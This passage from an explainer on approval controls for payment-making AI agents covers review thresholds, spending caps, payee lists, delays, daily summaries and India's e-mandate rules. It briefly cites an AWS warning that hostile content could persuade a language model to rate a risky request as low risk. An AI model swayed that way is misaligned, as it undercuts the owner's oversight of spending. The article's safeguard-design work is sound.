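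Reviewers also refuse some sound payments. If the manager wrongly refuses one in 20 and each mistake costs $10 to fix, the average cost of a review rises to about $2.50 and the break-even rises to roughly $830.

### What the rule leaves out

The average loss doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000 costs only $50 on average, but a firm with $40,000 in the bank may not survive the full loss. The firm should have a person review any irreversible payment that it couldn't afford to lose, however unlikely a mistake seems.

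The rule also assumes that wrong payments are accidents, but a fraudster can choose the amount. Someone who learns that the firm reviews only payments above $667 will send invoices for $640. Wrong payments will then be much more common just below the threshold than they are on average. The reviewer is also less likely to notice a forgery than an accidental error, because the fraudster designed it to look right.

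The firm could have the manager review a random one in 20 of the smaller payments. If a fraudster sends ten small invoices, the manager has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one and about a 26% chance of seeing one and recognizing it as forged, so the review is useful but far from reliable. Checking where the money goes works better, because most fraudsters need the payment to reach an account they control, whatever the amount.

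The rule's biggest gap is that it misses repeated mistakes. Suppose a faulty stock counter reports every hour that the office is out of paper, and the agent places an $18 order each time. In a little over eight days, it places 200 orders and spends $3,600. The rule never requires a review, because reviewing each order would prevent an average loss of only 5 cents.

The calculation is wrong because it treats the 200 orders as unrelated. Stopping the first order and fixing its cause would have prevented all the others. If a mistake would repeat 200 times, L for the first order is $3,600, and reviewing it prevents an average loss of $10.80. So it makes sense to ask about the first order of any new kind, even a cheap one. That rule wouldn't help here, because the office has bought this paper for years.

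### Limits on the total, the payee and the timing

Five other controls can cover some of these gaps. The last column applies each one alone to the runaway paper orders.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses | Loss on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $300 a month on small orders | Many small mistakes that add up | Mistakes that fit under the cap | $288 |
| List of allowed payees | Payments to strangers and look-alike shops | Wrong orders from a listed shop | $3,600 |
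| Review of every new payee | A fraudster's first invoice | Mistakes with familiar payees | $3,600 |
| 24-hour delay with a right to cancel | Anything the person notices in time | Everything, if the person is away | Nothing if the manager cancels on the first day, otherwise up to $3,600 |
| Daily summary | Unusual patterns, such as 24 orders from one shop | The payments that have already gone | Up to $432 if the manager acts on the first summary |

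A cumulative cap limits the total over a period. With a $300 cap, the agent can place 16 paper orders, and the 17th has to wait for a person. The firm might set the cap at about twice its normal monthly spending on such orders, so that ordinary months don't trigger it. If the cap resets on the first of the month, a fault at the end of the month can use it up twice within two days. A cap on any 30-day period avoids this. The bank or card company, rather than the agent, should track the total. Two agents with separate cards may each have their own cap.

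The reports on Walmart's Agent Profiles don't make clear whether the customer's limit applies to each purchase or to the total. A $50 limit on each purchase would let all 200 paper orders through, while a $50 limit on the total would stop the third order.

A list of allowed payees is most useful for bank transfers and less useful for online marketplaces, where one payee can stand for thousands of sellers. The agent must not be able to edit the list, which should contain account numbers as well as names because a forged invoice may carry the right name.

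A firm should review every new payee, whatever the amount, because a fraudster could send a harmless-looking $5 invoice to get onto the list of known payees and a $600 one later. These reviews cost little. At $2 each, a firm that adds three suppliers a month spends $6 a month on them. A familiar supplier with a changed account number should count as new. This rule would send the forged hosting invoice to the manager even if the firm normally let the hosting bill go out without asking.

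With delayed sending, software holds the payment for a day and then releases it unless the person cancels. Sending the payment without a reply is acceptable here because the person allowed it in advance. The delay is most useful for transfers that nobody can reverse, but it doesn't suit a plane ticket whose price may rise. The person should be able to cancel at the bank, not just through the agent.

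A daily summary takes about the same time to read whether it covers three payments or 30. At $2 a day, it costs about $40 a month, compared with $200 for approving all 100 payments in the earlier example. The figures should come from the bank's records, grouped by payee and shown next to those for a normal month, so that 24 paper orders stand out. But the summary helps only when somebody reads it. If the stock counter fails at 5 p.m. on Friday and the manager returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent can place about 64 orders, worth $1,152. Adding the cap limits the loss to $288.

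For the office, these controls could combine like this:

- The agent pays without asking if it has paid the same account before, the amount is below the threshold and the month's total is under the cap.
- It asks about new payees, changed accounts, larger amounts and anything that would exceed the cap.
- Software holds irreversible transfers for a day.
- The manager gets a summary every working day.

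The agent shouldn't decide which of these rules applies. AWS warns that hostile content could persuade a language model to rate a request as low risk, so fixed rules should determine the outcome. AWS's baseline is also more cautious than this arrangement, because it counts financial transactions among the higher-risk operations that need stricter approval. But AWS accepts that asking about everything leads people to approve requests without checking them, and it lets a reviewer give standing approval to a routine operation. Such approvals should be narrow and easy to revoke, and riskier ones should need regular renewal or not be available at all. An approval for "paper from this shop, up to $25 an order" would be narrow enough, while one for "office supplies" would probably be too broad.

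### India's rules on recurring payments

India already requires advance notice of most recurring payments, and fresh authentication for those above a certain amount. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), which took effect on April 21, covers recurring payments by card, prepaid account or UPI, the country's instant payment system. It calls the customer's standing permission an e-mandate.

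Suppose a customer in India pays a hosting company ₹12,000 a month. The payments would work like this:

1. The customer registers the e-mandate and confirms it with an additional factor of authentication, an extra identity check. The e-mandate has an end date, which the customer can change. If the amount varies, the customer can set a maximum for each payment.
2. The first payment also needs the extra check, which the customer can combine with registration.
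3. At least 24 hours before each later payment, the card issuer or other provider notifies the customer of the merchant, the amount, the time and the reason.
4. The customer can opt out of that payment or of the whole e-mandate. Opting out also takes an extra identity check.
5. If the customer does nothing, the payment goes ahead, and the provider sends a second notice afterwards.

If the bill rises above ₹15,000 (less than $200), the customer has to authenticate again. The limit is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. The Reserve Bank doesn't explain the higher limit, but it fits the break-even rule, because these payments usually go to established financial firms and are probably less likely to be wrong. Automatic top-ups for road-toll tags and transit cards don't need advance notice. Such notice would be impractical for a driver who runs out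 of credit on the highway.

The notice comes from the payment provider, not from the merchant or an agent, and the customer has a full day to react. Like any delay, this protects only people who read their messages. The extra identity check makes it harder for an intruder to cancel someone's payments, but it also makes stopping a payment more work than letting it go through.

The rules don't limit the total of several payments. Under them, other limits set by the customer also don't apply to e-mandate payments. A faulty merchant system could therefore take ₹1,500 from a customer 200 times, or ₹300,000 in all, with no extra check after the first payment. The customer would get a notice before each payment, so they should notice the fault soon.

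The framework doesn't mention AI agents. It is better suited to an agent that maintains a subscription than to one that compares shops every week and buys from the cheapest, since those purchases may not count as recurring. The 24-hour notice would also rule out anything the customer needs the same day.

### When to raise the limits

Forestell's thousand approvals may be weak evidence that the agent no longer needs checking. Suppose it gets five purchases in 1,000 wrong and the customer notices only 20% of the wrong ones. There is about a 37% chance that the customer approves all 1,000 without objecting. The customer would then give more freedom to an agent that had made several mistakes.

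Comparing a sample of past payments with the original invoices or orders would give better evidence. If the sample has no errors and the daily summaries have shown nothing odd, the firm can raise one limit at a time, for example from $25 to $50 per paper order. It should check again after a change of model or supplier software, since the old record may no longer apply.

Until liability is settled, the cap on total spending should be no more than the customer or firm could afford to lose. For a household, Walmart's suggested $50 to $200 seems a reasonable starting point, if it applies to total spending.
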